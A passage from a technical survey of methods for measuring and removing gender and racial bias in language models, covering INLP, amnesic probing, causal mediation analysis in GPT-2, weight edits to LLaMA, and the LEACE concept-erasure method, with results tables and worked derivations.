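| Ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TPR gap before | TPR gap after |
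|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

As the ratio rises, the original classifier becomes more accurate and less fair, presumably because it uses dialect as a shortcut to sentiment. Removing the shortcut should return accuracy to roughly 76%, its level on the balanced data. At ratios of 0.7 and 0.8, accuracy fell about ten points below that, which suggests that INLP also removed information about sentiment. At 0.8, the gap narrowed a great deal over the first 180 rounds with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy then fell sharply. Users have to choose when to stop, and INLP doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

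### Gender within a profession

Ravfogel and colleagues call a classifier oblivious if it cannot take gender into account, and they warn that obliviousness is not the same as equal opportunity. Equal opportunity compares men and women in the same profession, whereas linear guardedness means that no linear classifier can predict gender across the whole dataset. A linear classifier can still sometimes predict gender within a single profession, such as nursing.

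Suppose one number in the activations averages +1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons. If all four groups are the same size, the number averages zero for both women and men, and a linear classifier cannot use it to predict gender. Among nurses alone, though, it separates the genders. If the profession classifier treats a high value as evidence for "nurse", it will recognise a larger share of female nurses than of male nurses, and the TPR gap will persist.

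They addressed this by training each round's gender classifier on the biographies of a single, randomly chosen profession. This gradually removes gender from each profession separately, but it takes many rounds, up to 300 with BERT. They used this variant for both the biographies and the tweets. Leakage within professions was also a problem for later erasure methods. They also caution that the training data must resemble the people the classifier will be used on, and that a nonlinear classifier applied to the representations could still detect the attribute.

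Another limit affects anyone who wants to publish "cleaned" data. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (Johansson, 2024) examined datasets in which the same examples were used to learn the projection and then transformed by it. In the simplest case, the projection makes the average vectors of two groups identical. Leaving one example out then shifts its group's average away from it, so the example is closer to the other group's average. A classifier that picks the nearest average will therefore guess wrong almost every time, and reversing its guesses will reveal the correct group.

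Johansson found this pattern in experiments with INLP on product reviews labelled positive or negative. An algorithm that grouped dissimilar reviews together often reconstructed the deleted labels perfectly, and it worked best when the vectors had many more dimensions than there were reviews. The effect does not arise if researchers compute the projection from a separate set of examples, and training a fair classifier on projected data is still reasonable. But INLP doesn't protect privacy, though its inventors had not claimed that it would.

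### Erasing a property to see whether a model uses it

Erasure can also test whether a model uses a property that a probe can detect, because removing a property the model relies on should change its behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP this way in *Amnesic Probing*, making it an interpretability tool.

They studied BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. They used INLP to erase grammatical properties, such as a word's part of speech or whether it begins a phrase, from BERT's final activations. They then passed the result to the layer that predicts words and measured how often the prediction was still correct. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was about 94%.

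Deleting any information from a representation may hurt the model's performance, so the experiments included two controls. One removed the same number of random directions. The other gave the deleted labels back to the model, retrained the prediction layer, and checked whether performance recovered.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
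|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe can tell fairly well whether a word starts a phrase, but erasing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Erasing part of speech harmed them a great deal. In a version of the experiment where BERT had to guess hidden words, this erasure changed "and" to "rotate" and "of" to "say". Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure. With so few properties, this is weak evidence about probes in general, but the phrase result alone shows that a probe can detect a property at a layer where the model does not use it.

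By this point the work no longer dealt with gender or race. Three of the four researchers had helped develop INLP, and the same European Research Council grant supported both papers. A single laboratory had developed the method for a fairness problem and then applied it to an interpretability problem.

### Damage to other information

The conclusions of amnesic probing depend on INLP deleting the chosen property and nothing else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that it often deletes other information too, because a classifier trained to predict gender will also use anything correlated with gender.

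The earlier projection can illustrate this if the first number in each vector indicates profession, the second indicates gender, and a fair profession classifier uses only the first. An ideal gender classifier would have weights (0, 1), but if gender and profession are correlated in the training data, it may learn (0.6, 0.8) instead. Projection then turns the vectors of two people with the same profession score, (2, 1) and (2, −1), into (0.8, −0.6) and (1.76, −1.32). The fair classifier gave both people a score of 2 before projection, but now gives them 0.8 and 1.76 because their gender values differ. It would give someone at (2, 4) a score of −0.64 and assign them the wrong profession. Further rounds of projection cannot undo this mixing of gender into the profession score.

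Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the gender features alone would allow perfect predictions. Their proof concerns classifiers that leave the widest possible margin between the two groups. If the people nearest the boundary also differ in profession, a boundary that uses profession as well as gender has a wider margin, so training produces that boundary.

The experiments used classifiers that could not be using the unwanted property, because each was trained on examples that all had the same value of it. Removing the property should therefore have changed nothing. But on a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, accuracy fell to chance whenever the property and the correct answer were correlated. On two collections of tweets, with gender and race as the properties, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping INLP early did not reliably prevent this damage. On an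 artificial task in which sentence length should have been irrelevant, a classifier that had ignored length began to depend on it after some rounds of INLP. Under amnesic probing, these drops in accuracy would have counted as evidence that the classifiers had used the property.

The random-direction control does not catch this error, because random directions are not correlated with the task. Restoring the labels is a better check, but it can also mislead. When Elazar and colleagues restored the 12 part-of-speech labels, word accuracy rose to 97.3%, above the original 94.1%, so the labels and the extra training did more than reverse the loss caused by the removal.

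The objection has less force against the results on biographies. Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier frozen in their main experiments, whereas INLP's designers retrain the last layer, which can recover profession from the undamaged dimensions. To get a gender classifier that ignored the task, Kumar's team trained it on examples sharing a single task label, as the profession-by-profession variant of INLP does in every round. BERT's accuracy also fell by only 5.7 points, far from a collapse. But the tweet classifiers used the same variant and still lost far more accuracy than the missing shortcut would explain, so the variant does not protect against removing too many directions.

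Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the BERT study in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. In their rerun, INLP removed 779 directions to erase grammatical relations, but a BERT vector has only 768 numbers, so some of the directions must have been redundant. Removing that many random directions did even more harm than INLP, and the same was true for the 45 parts of speech. The INLP results therefore gave no evidence that BERT used either property.

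They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per category, the difference between that category's average and the average of everything else. Removing 45 directions for the 45 parts of speech lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions lowered it only to 93.9%. LEACE, a method that computes the erasure in closed form, gave similar results. BERT seems to use part of speech, as the original study concluded, but the fall to 12.3% greatly exaggerated how much. Mean projection also came from research on bias. Fokkens and Sommerauer had helped develop it in 2022 to remove protected attributes.

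Erasure may also be the wrong kind of intervention for finding out what a model uses. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on BERT, using the task of matching a verb to a singular or plural subject. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how fully it changed the target property and how little it disturbed another one, then combined the two scores. At the final layer, INLP scored 0.46. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but pushes the activations to the opposite value instead of deleting the property, scored 0.83. A plausible reason is that English has no noun that is neither singular nor plural, so erasure creates activations that no real sentence would produce. For gender, moving a biography from the female side to the male side is a more natural test than removing gender altogether, though a biography with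 no gender cues is possible.

### Who used the method afterwards

Interpretability researchers kept using INLP after better tools appeared. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 citations of it since 2024 in papers that mentioned neither mean projection nor LEACE. Its test data also became standard. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) present methods meant to remove the nonlinear traces that INLP leaves behind. Both use Bias in Bios, which was built to expose unfair treatment in recruiting, and the tweets labelled by dialect as benchmarks for erasure.

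Bias researchers have also used INLP. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of gender bias in BERT, credits INLP's developers with the argument that gender is spread over hundreds of directions. *IndicFairFace* (2026) introduces a collection of Indian faces for auditing models that connect images with text. It also applies INLP's train-and-project loop to reduce geographical bias in those models, stopping when a classifier's accuracy reaches about 50%.

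## Causal mediation analysis of gender bias in GPT-2

Erasing gender from a layer's activations can show whether later layers rely on it, but not which attention heads or neurons carry it. To find those components, Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates a cause's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that bypasses it.

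### Direct and indirect effects

The paper illustrates mediation analysis with an example from medicine. A drug gives some patients headaches, these patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease the drug is meant to treat. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the patients' health and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, a neuron or attention head to the aspirin, and the relative probability the model assigns to two pronouns to the patient's health.

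A model is easier to study than a patient because researchers can run it on the same sentence as often as they like and set any component to any value. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so a clinical trial has to compare averages across groups.

As the outcome, Vig and colleagues use a ratio of two probabilities. For a prompt u,

y(u) = P(anti-stereotypical pronoun | u) / P(stereotypical pronoun | u)

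A ratio of 1 means that the model favours neither pronoun, and a ratio below 1 means that it follows the stereotype. For "The nurse said that", the probabilities of 3.1% for "he" and 22.4% for "she" give a ratio of about 0.14. The researchers then replace "nurse" with "man". The model now gives "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, and the ratio rises to about 13.1. The total effect (TE) is the proportional change:

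TE = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

For a profession with a male stereotype, such as doctor, they substitute "woman" and put "she" on top of the ratio.

Two further runs divide this effect for a mediator z. The natural direct effect (NDE) is the change in the ratio when the prompt says "man" but z keeps the value it had for "nurse". The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the change when the prompt still says "nurse" but z takes the value it would have for "man":

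NDE = y(man, with z from "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1

NIE = y(nurse, with z from "man") / y(nurse) − 1

The researchers average each effect over all prompts. Both runs are examples of activation patching.

Suppose z is a group of neurons, and giving them their "man" values raises the ratio for the nurse prompt from 0.14 to 0.28. The indirect effect is then 0.28/0.14 − 1 = 1. If the ratio for the "man" prompt is 12.96 when these neurons keep their "nurse" values, the direct effect is 12.96/0.14 − 1, or about 91.6. In this invented case, the two effects add up to the total effect, and nearly all of it bypasses these neurons.

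### The prompts

Vig and colleagues tested neurons with 2,873 prompts, which they made by combining 17 sentence templates, such as "The [profession] said that" and "The [profession] was promoted because", with 169 professions. The professions came from the list Bolukbasi and colleagues had used in their work on word embeddings. Crowd workers had rated how male or female each word was by definition, like "actress", and by stereotype, like "nurse". The researchers patched neurons only at the position of the profession.

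To test attention heads, they used Winobias and Winogender, two collections of sentences that other researchers had written to expose gender bias in coreference resolution. One prompt reads "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". A model that continues with "was caring" has presumably taken "she" to mean the nurse, the stereotypical reading, while one that continues with "was screaming" has presumably taken it to mean the farmer. Here the ratio compares the two continuations, the change to the prompt replaces "she" with "he", and the mediators are the attention weights, which determine how much a head draws from each earlier word.

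The main part of Winobias had 160 suitable sentences, and Winogender had 44. For the main results, the researchers dropped sentences with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of those with a positive one. This left 87 Winobias sentences for GPT-2 small and raised its average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The main results therefore describe sentences on which the model was already known to follow the stereotype.

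### A few heads and many neurons

In GPT-2 small, patching ten heads changed the ratio as much as patching all 144. A search that added the most useful head at each step selected its first six heads from layers 4 and 5, in the middle of the network. In the sentence about the nurse and the farmer, one of the most influential heads attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical person, another to the words after that person, and a third to the other person.

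Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect when the search added them, so the ten heads match a total in which other contributions partly cancel. The heads worked largely independently. When Vig and colleagues patched each head separately and added up the effects, the sum differed from the effect of patching all of them together by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model.

Neurons behaved very differently. In GPT-2 small, the effects of patching each neuron separately added up to 4.0, but patching them all at once had an effect of 112.3. Patching about 4% of the neurons was enough to match that effect, and 57% of these were in the embedding layer, which turns each word into a vector, or in the first layer after it.

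The experiment's design partly explains this concentration. The embedding layer contains only the word and its position, so patching every number there is the same as typing "man" instead of "nurse". A smaller rise in the middle layers is more informative, because by then the network has begun to process the word. The early concentration was also less consistent across models than the sparsity of the attention heads. In most of the five models from other families, the neurons' effects declined gradually from layer to layer, and in Transformer-XL they rose through the first third of the layers.

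For attention heads, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. This was surprising because neural networks are nonlinear, so the effects need not add up. The sum holds exactly when patching a head changes the ratio by the same amount whether the prompt contains "she" or "he". In GPT-2 small, the two amounts were close on average, with a slope of 1.04, though they varied between sentences (R² = 0.78). For all neurons together, the sum holds by definition because no path bypasses them.

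In every GPT-2 model except the smallest, most of the effect passed through the attention heads. The rest may have come from the pronoun itself, since "he" could make "was caring" less likely regardless of what the sentence said about nurses.

### Whether larger models are more biased

Vig and colleagues measured total effects in five sizes of GPT-2 and in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights.

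| Model | Parameters | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 117 million | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Distilled | 82 million | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| Small | 117 million | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| Medium | 345 million | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| Large | 774 million | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| Extra large | 1,558 million | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

The random model had almost no effect on the professions prompts, so the effect there comes from training. The researchers also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias, presumably because they imitate their training text more closely. The Winobias and Winogender results support this conclusion, with a rank correlation of 0.9 between size and total effect across the five trained models on both datasets. On the professions prompts, the correlation is only 0.1. The smallest model has the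 second-largest effect, and without the extra-large model, the effect would tend to fall as size increases. The researchers acknowledge that size and effect are not well correlated on these prompts.

Results from other models weaken the claim further. On the professions prompts, the total effect fell from 29.6 in RoBERTa base to 1.8 in RoBERTa large, and from 3.7 to 1.8 in BERT, although both models' effects rose with size on Winobias. The choice of measure also matters. When the researchers replaced the ratio with the distance between the two probability distributions, the Winogender effects of all five GPT-2 models lay between 0.318 and 0.364, with no steady rise. Even on Winobias, a larger effect may partly reflect greater skill at working out whom a pronoun refers to. A model without this skill cannot apply a stereotype to the answer, and larger models probably have more of it.

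Averages of ratios are sensitive to a few extreme prompts. With "woman" as the subject, "she" was between 2.5 and 45.1 times as likely as "he", depending on the template.

The paper probably swaps the female and male labels in one breakdown of its results. For GPT-2 small, it reports an average total effect of 129.36 for female-stereotyped professions and 15.16 for male-stereotyped ones, and suggests that society sees women's professions more narrowly. But for the overall average to be 112.28, as reported, about 85% of the professions would have to be female-stereotyped, and the paper lists 29 female-stereotyped professions and 130 male-stereotyped ones.

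### Stereotypes and ordinary grammar

A model with no stereotype about nurses would still have a large total effect. If "he" and "she" were equally likely after "The nurse said that", the ratio would be 1. Replacing "nurse" with "man" would still raise it to 13.1, giving a total effect of 12.1. This effect comes from the model correctly associating "man" with "he", which it should keep doing. A head or neuron with a large indirect effect may therefore carry a stereotype, ordinary grammatical information, or both.

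Vig and colleagues relate their method to individual fairness, the principle that a system should treat similar individuals similarly. They suggest regarding "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" as similar individuals. But the second states the person's gender, so it isn't unfair for a model to choose different pronouns after them.

The design also treats gender as binary. As a first step beyond this, the researchers replaced each profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The average effects were much smaller, between 7.5 and 12.5 for the four smaller GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 medium, the effects were also spread more evenly across the layers. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. However, "they" can also be plural, as in "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", and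 the experiment cannot separate the two meanings.

The templates make sentences easy to compare, but they cover little of ordinary language, and some, such as "The nurse desired that", are rare in real text. A component that matters in these sentences may matter less when a model writes a reference letter.

### From gender to facts

Researchers soon applied the method to a subject unrelated to bias. Yonatan Belinkov, one of its developers, co-wrote *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which uses a version called causal tracing to investigate where a language model stores facts. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

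The clean run is an ordinary one, in which the model predicts "Seattle" and the researchers record all its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model will probably get the answer wrong. In the third run they add the same noise but restore one activation vector to its clean value. If the model then recovers the answer, that vector must carry information that matters for it. The effects are simple differences in the probability of the correct word:

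total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(corrupted, one vector restored) − P(corrupted)

Vig and colleagues inserted an activation from one intact sentence into another, whereas Meng and colleagues added noise to a sentence's representation and then restored some of the original activations. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL gave to the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, regained 8.7 points. Restoring the outputs of MLP layers at that position regained up to 6.6 points, while restoring those of attention layers regained at most 1.6.

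The researchers took this as evidence that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject. They then built ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such MLP so that the model, for example, places the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But later work showed that the places causal tracing identifies do not predict where an edit will succeed. Similarly, a component that carries a bias may not be the best one to change when trying to remove that bias.

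Meng and colleagues' 2022 paper on ROME credited the 2020 study for the idea of applying mediation analysis to a language model, but some later readers did not know about that study. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, a popular guide, credited activation patching to the ROME paper, although the 2020 study and Atticus Geiger's group both had earlier claims. Neel Nanda, a prominent mechanistic interpretability researcher, meant the guide as "a canonical source" for the field's vocabulary, but someone who learned the technique from it would have had no reason to connect activation patching with gender bias. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who pointed out the error, also note that Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but ROME, which depends on it, as something else.

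*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) also connects the gender bias study with the work on facts, using both as examples to introduce mediation analysis.

### Retraining the heads that mediation finds

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023), Chintam, Beloch and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam also applied the method to bias, but with software from the mechanistic interpretability community. They looked for the attention heads that bring gender information to the end of the prompt in GPT-2 small, then retrained only those heads. They used the professions templates with a longer list of 299 professions, for a total of 5,083 prompts.

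They compared mediation analysis with two other ways of finding heads. Automated circuit discovery patches the connections between components and discards those that make little difference. Their own method, DiffMask+, gives every head a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights together to find a small set of heads that changes the pronoun with as little effect as possible on the model's other predictions. Each method selected ten heads, five of which were selected by all three. Most were in the last layers, not the middle ones as in 2020, probably because predicting a pronoun and resolving one are different tasks.

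To reduce the bias, the team retrained the selected heads on natural sentences containing equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. *Taking a Step Back* (van der Wal, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the team's members, gives the full results. The bias scores in the table below are the share of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the stereotypical version, so 0.50 would mean no preference. CrowS-Pairs is a collection of such pairs, and only its gender pairs are used here. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

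| Part retrained | CrowS-Pairs | Winobias | Professions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.7 |
| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.2 |
| Last four attention layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26.7 |
| Ten random heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.7 |
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 27.6 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.8 |

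Retraining ten heads damaged the model much less than retraining all of it. But retraining ten random heads did equally little damage, so the advantage came from changing few weights, not from choosing the right ones. Only retraining the selected heads reduced the bias on CrowS-Pairs, but the random heads did slightly better on Winobias. All the improvements are small, and on the professions prompts every version still preferred the stereotypical pronoun more than 80% of the time.

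The thesis also gives identical scores for the heads found by mediation analysis and those found by circuit discovery, although the two sets share only seven of their ten heads. One set of scores may therefore be a copying error.

Van der Wal then tested two Dutch versions of GPT-2. In the small one, retraining the heads selected by mediation analysis lowered the professions score from 0.80 to 0.60, but retraining random heads lowered it to 0.59. He concludes that the information must be somewhat distributed. The choice of heads mattered more in the medium-sized model, where the score fell to 0.68 with the selected heads and to 0.77 with random ones. Retraining the selected heads raised perplexity only from 36.6 to 38.4.

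The heads may not be specific to bias. Van der Wal points out that earlier work had found a circuit for ordinary, unbiased pronoun resolution in GPT-2 small, and that this circuit contains six to nine of the ten heads from each of the three methods. One would expect this overlap if the total effect combines stereotypes with knowledge of grammatical gender.

### Editing the weights of larger models

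A group at Charles University in Prague tried to separate the two. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, studied LLaMA, a family of models from Meta with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. They used the old crowd ratings of professions, on a scale from −1 for female to 1 for male, to fit an equation:

P(he) − P(she) = aₛ × stereotype rating + a_f × factual rating + b

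Here aₛ measures the influence of stereotypes, a_f the influence of gender that is part of a word's meaning, and b any general preference for "he". The word "lifeguard" has a factual rating of 0 and a stereotype rating of 0.6. For the smallest LLaMA model, the equation predicts that "he" will be more likely than "she" by 0.235 × 0.6 + 0.072, or about 21 percentage points.

Limisiewicz and colleagues then used causal tracing in the manner of the work on facts. They added noise to the profession, restored the output of one MLP at a time, and fitted the equation to the results. In the smallest model, which has 32 layers, MLPs in layers 18 to 25 had a strong influence at the last word of the prompt and seemed to carry less factual gender than earlier ones. The researchers therefore edited MLPs in the upper part of the network, in layers 21 to 29. For each, they found 256 directions that linked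 stereotypical prompts to gendered pronouns, and multiplied the MLP's output weights W by a projection:

new W = (I − P) W

where I leaves a vector unchanged and P keeps only the part of it along those directions. After the edit, the MLP can no longer write anything along them. INLP uses the same kind of projection, but here the change is a permanent part of the model's weights and needs no extra step when the model runs.

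| Model | Stereotype influence aₛ | Factual influence a_f | Winobias gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 40.3 → 31.5 points |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 35.7 → 31.1 points |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 36.0 → 26.7 points |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 35.7 → 27.2 points |

The WinoBias gap is the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it. In the smallest model, the edit removed the influence of stereotypes on pronouns almost completely, but it also removed 88% of the influence of factual gender. The word "actress" would thus do much less to make the edited model choose "she". In the largest model, both influences fell by between a fifth and a quarter. Choosing layers by causal tracing was not precise enough to separate stereotypes from the meanings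 of words.

The change in pronoun prediction did not fully carry over to coreference. In the smallest model, stereotypes no longer affected the choice between "he" and "she", but a WinoBias gap of 31.5 points remained. The edits did little harm to most other abilities, though the largest model's score on a set of easy science questions fell from 73.9% to 67.7%.

### Combinations of components

In causal mediation analysis, testing components one at a time misses combinations that have a large effect only together, but testing every combination takes far too long. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem using the same bias ratio, datasets and GPT-2 models as the 2020 study, along with newer models such as Llama-3.2-1B.

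Their solution is to patch each component partially. A component with weight m produces

(1 − m) × its normal output + m × its output for the altered prompt

The weights can take any value from 0 to 1, so an algorithm can improve them all gradually, as in ordinary training. A penalty pushes most of them to 0 and the rest to 1, which leaves a definite set of components. On GPT-2 medium with the Winogender sentences, this method took about a minute and a half, while the step-by-step search from 2020 took almost six hours to find sets of heads that were only slightly better.

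The importance of considering heads in combination varies by model. In GPT-2 small, the 40% of heads chosen by the new method had an average effect of 0.119 on Winobias, compared with 0.114 for the heads with the largest separate effects. This is consistent with the earlier finding that heads in GPT-2 act largely independently. In Llama-3.2-1B, the averages were 2.747 and 0.415. The effect is a ratio with no upper limit, so a few sentences could account for much of that difference. Still, the difference suggests that ranking heads one by one, as the Amsterdam team did in GPT-2 small, could miss much of the effect in newer models.

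Yan and colleagues, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM Research, use gender bias and factual recall as test cases for a search algorithm. They do not try to make any model less biased.

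## LEACE and the erasure of a concept in closed form

Mediation analysis looks for the components that carry a bias. Concept erasure doesn't need to locate them, because it removes information from a whole layer at once. INLP often deleted a hundred or more directions and damaged other information as a result. Its successors, R-LACE and LEACE, need to delete only one direction for a binary attribute.

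### One direction instead of a hundred

INLP trains a gender classifier and deletes the direction that the classifier reads. But the best direction for reading gender isn't necessarily the best one to delete, so a new classifier can often still find gender afterwards. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searched directly for the deletion that does most harm to every linear classifier. Three of the four researchers had worked on INLP, and the fourth, Ryan Cotterell, was at ETH Zurich. Their method, R-LACE, sets a classifier with weights θ against a projection P that removes k dimensions:

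minimise over θ, maximise over P: Σ L(y, θ · Px)

Here y is the person's gender and L is the prediction error. Training alternates between adjusting θ to lower the error and adjusting P to raise it. This resembles the adversarial training that Elazar and Goldberg had found unreliable, but the optimization problem is much easier to solve because the network stays fixed and P can only delete directions.

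The researchers compared R-LACE with INLP on Bias in Bios, using BERT activations and retraining the profession classifier after each deletion. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Method | Dimensions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
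| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |

R-LACE achieved most of INLP's reduction in the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. The result also contradicts the same group's earlier belief that gender occupies many directions, which they had based on INLP's many rounds. For linear classifiers, removing one well-chosen direction is enough.

The benefit nearly disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned BERT on the profession task before applying R-LACE. Erasure then lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 96.9% to 54.6%, close to chance, but the TPR gap between women and men only fell from 0.123 to 0.117.

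R-LACE finds its projection by gradual optimisation. For linear regression, however, the same paper derives an exact solution, which deletes the direction given by the covariance between the activations and the attribute.

### Equal averages

In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found an exact answer for classification too. The team came from Bar-Ilan University, ETH Zurich, the consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton and EleutherAI, a non-profit group that develops open language models. It included Ravfogel and Cotterell from the R-LACE project.

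The main theorem of the LEACE paper is that activations linearly guard an attribute exactly when every class has the same average activation vector. For binary gender, the average vector for women must equal the average vector for men. Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss of the average of several predictions is never greater than the average of their separate losses, as is true of squared error and the loss used in logistic regression.

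One half of the proof assumes that the women's and men's vectors have the same average. Any linear predictor's average prediction for a group equals its prediction for the group's average vector, so its average prediction is the same for both groups. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss over each group is at least the loss from guessing that shared value for everyone in the group. A constant guess of that value therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor.

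The other half starts from the assumption that no linear classifier beats a constant guess. Let z be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let p be the share of women. Under the logistic loss, the best constant guess gives everyone a probability p of being a woman. If this is already optimal, no small change to the classifier's weights can lower the loss, so the gradient must be zero:

average of (p − z)x = 0

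The average of zx is p times the women's average vector, so the equation implies that the women's average equals the overall average. The men's average must then equal it too.

Equal averages are also equivalent to zero covariance between the attribute and every number in the activations. A researcher can impose this condition with algebra, without training a classifier. The theorem also shows that mean projection already prevents any linear classifier from recovering the attribute, although its developers had not proved this.

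### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Many edits make the averages equal, including one that replaces every vector with zero. LEACE is the linear edit, with a constant shift allowed, that changes the vectors least in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, and subtracting it centres the data. W whitens the result, rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. P keeps only the part that is correlated with gender, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the result from x removes the part of x that is linearly related to gender.

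For a binary attribute, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − d × [d · Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [d · Σ⁻¹d]

where d is the difference between the two groups' averages. LEACE reads the attribute along Σ⁻¹d, the direction that a least-squares probe would learn, but moves the vector along d. INLP uses a classifier's weights for both steps, and mean projection uses d for both.

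Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference with four equally common points, shown here with the coordinates swapped. Let x₂ and z each be +1 or −1, independently of each other, and let x₁ = x₂ + z. The data are centred, with covariance matrix

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

and only x₁ is correlated with z.

| z | Original (x₁, x₂) | Orthogonal projection (0, x₂) | LEACE (x₂, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
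| +1 | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The averages for the two values of z are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so d = (2, 0). An orthogonal projection deletes the first coordinate, giving a mean squared change of (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2. For LEACE, d · Σ⁻¹x = 2x₁ − 2x₂ and d · Σ⁻¹d = 4, so the formula subtracts (x₁ − x₂, 0) and leaves (x₂, x₂). Every point moves by 1, so the mean squared change is 1. LEACE changes the points less because x₂ is correlated with x₁ but contains no information about z, so x₂ can replace part of what the projection removes.

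Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because these move each point to the nearest point of a chosen subspace. But guarding only requires the edit to cancel d, not to move the points into a particular subspace, and LEACE uses that freedom. Affine concept editing, which researchers later applied to models that make hiring decisions, also moves activations towards a chosen neutral value instead of zero.

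### Biographies and parts of speech

LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit to activations from the last layer of BERT on the Bias in Bios dataset. R-LACE came close but took about a hundred times as long. The effect on profession prediction depended on whether the researchers retrained the classifier.

| Condition | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
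| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier retrained | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Before retraining, the correlation between the gap and the share of women in a profession also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. Retraining then undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. The 0.084 figure probably comes from applying the original classifier to the altered activations, since the researchers describe the later step as "re-fitting", but the paper is unclear about how they trained that classifier. The retrained result is the relevant one for activations that others will use.

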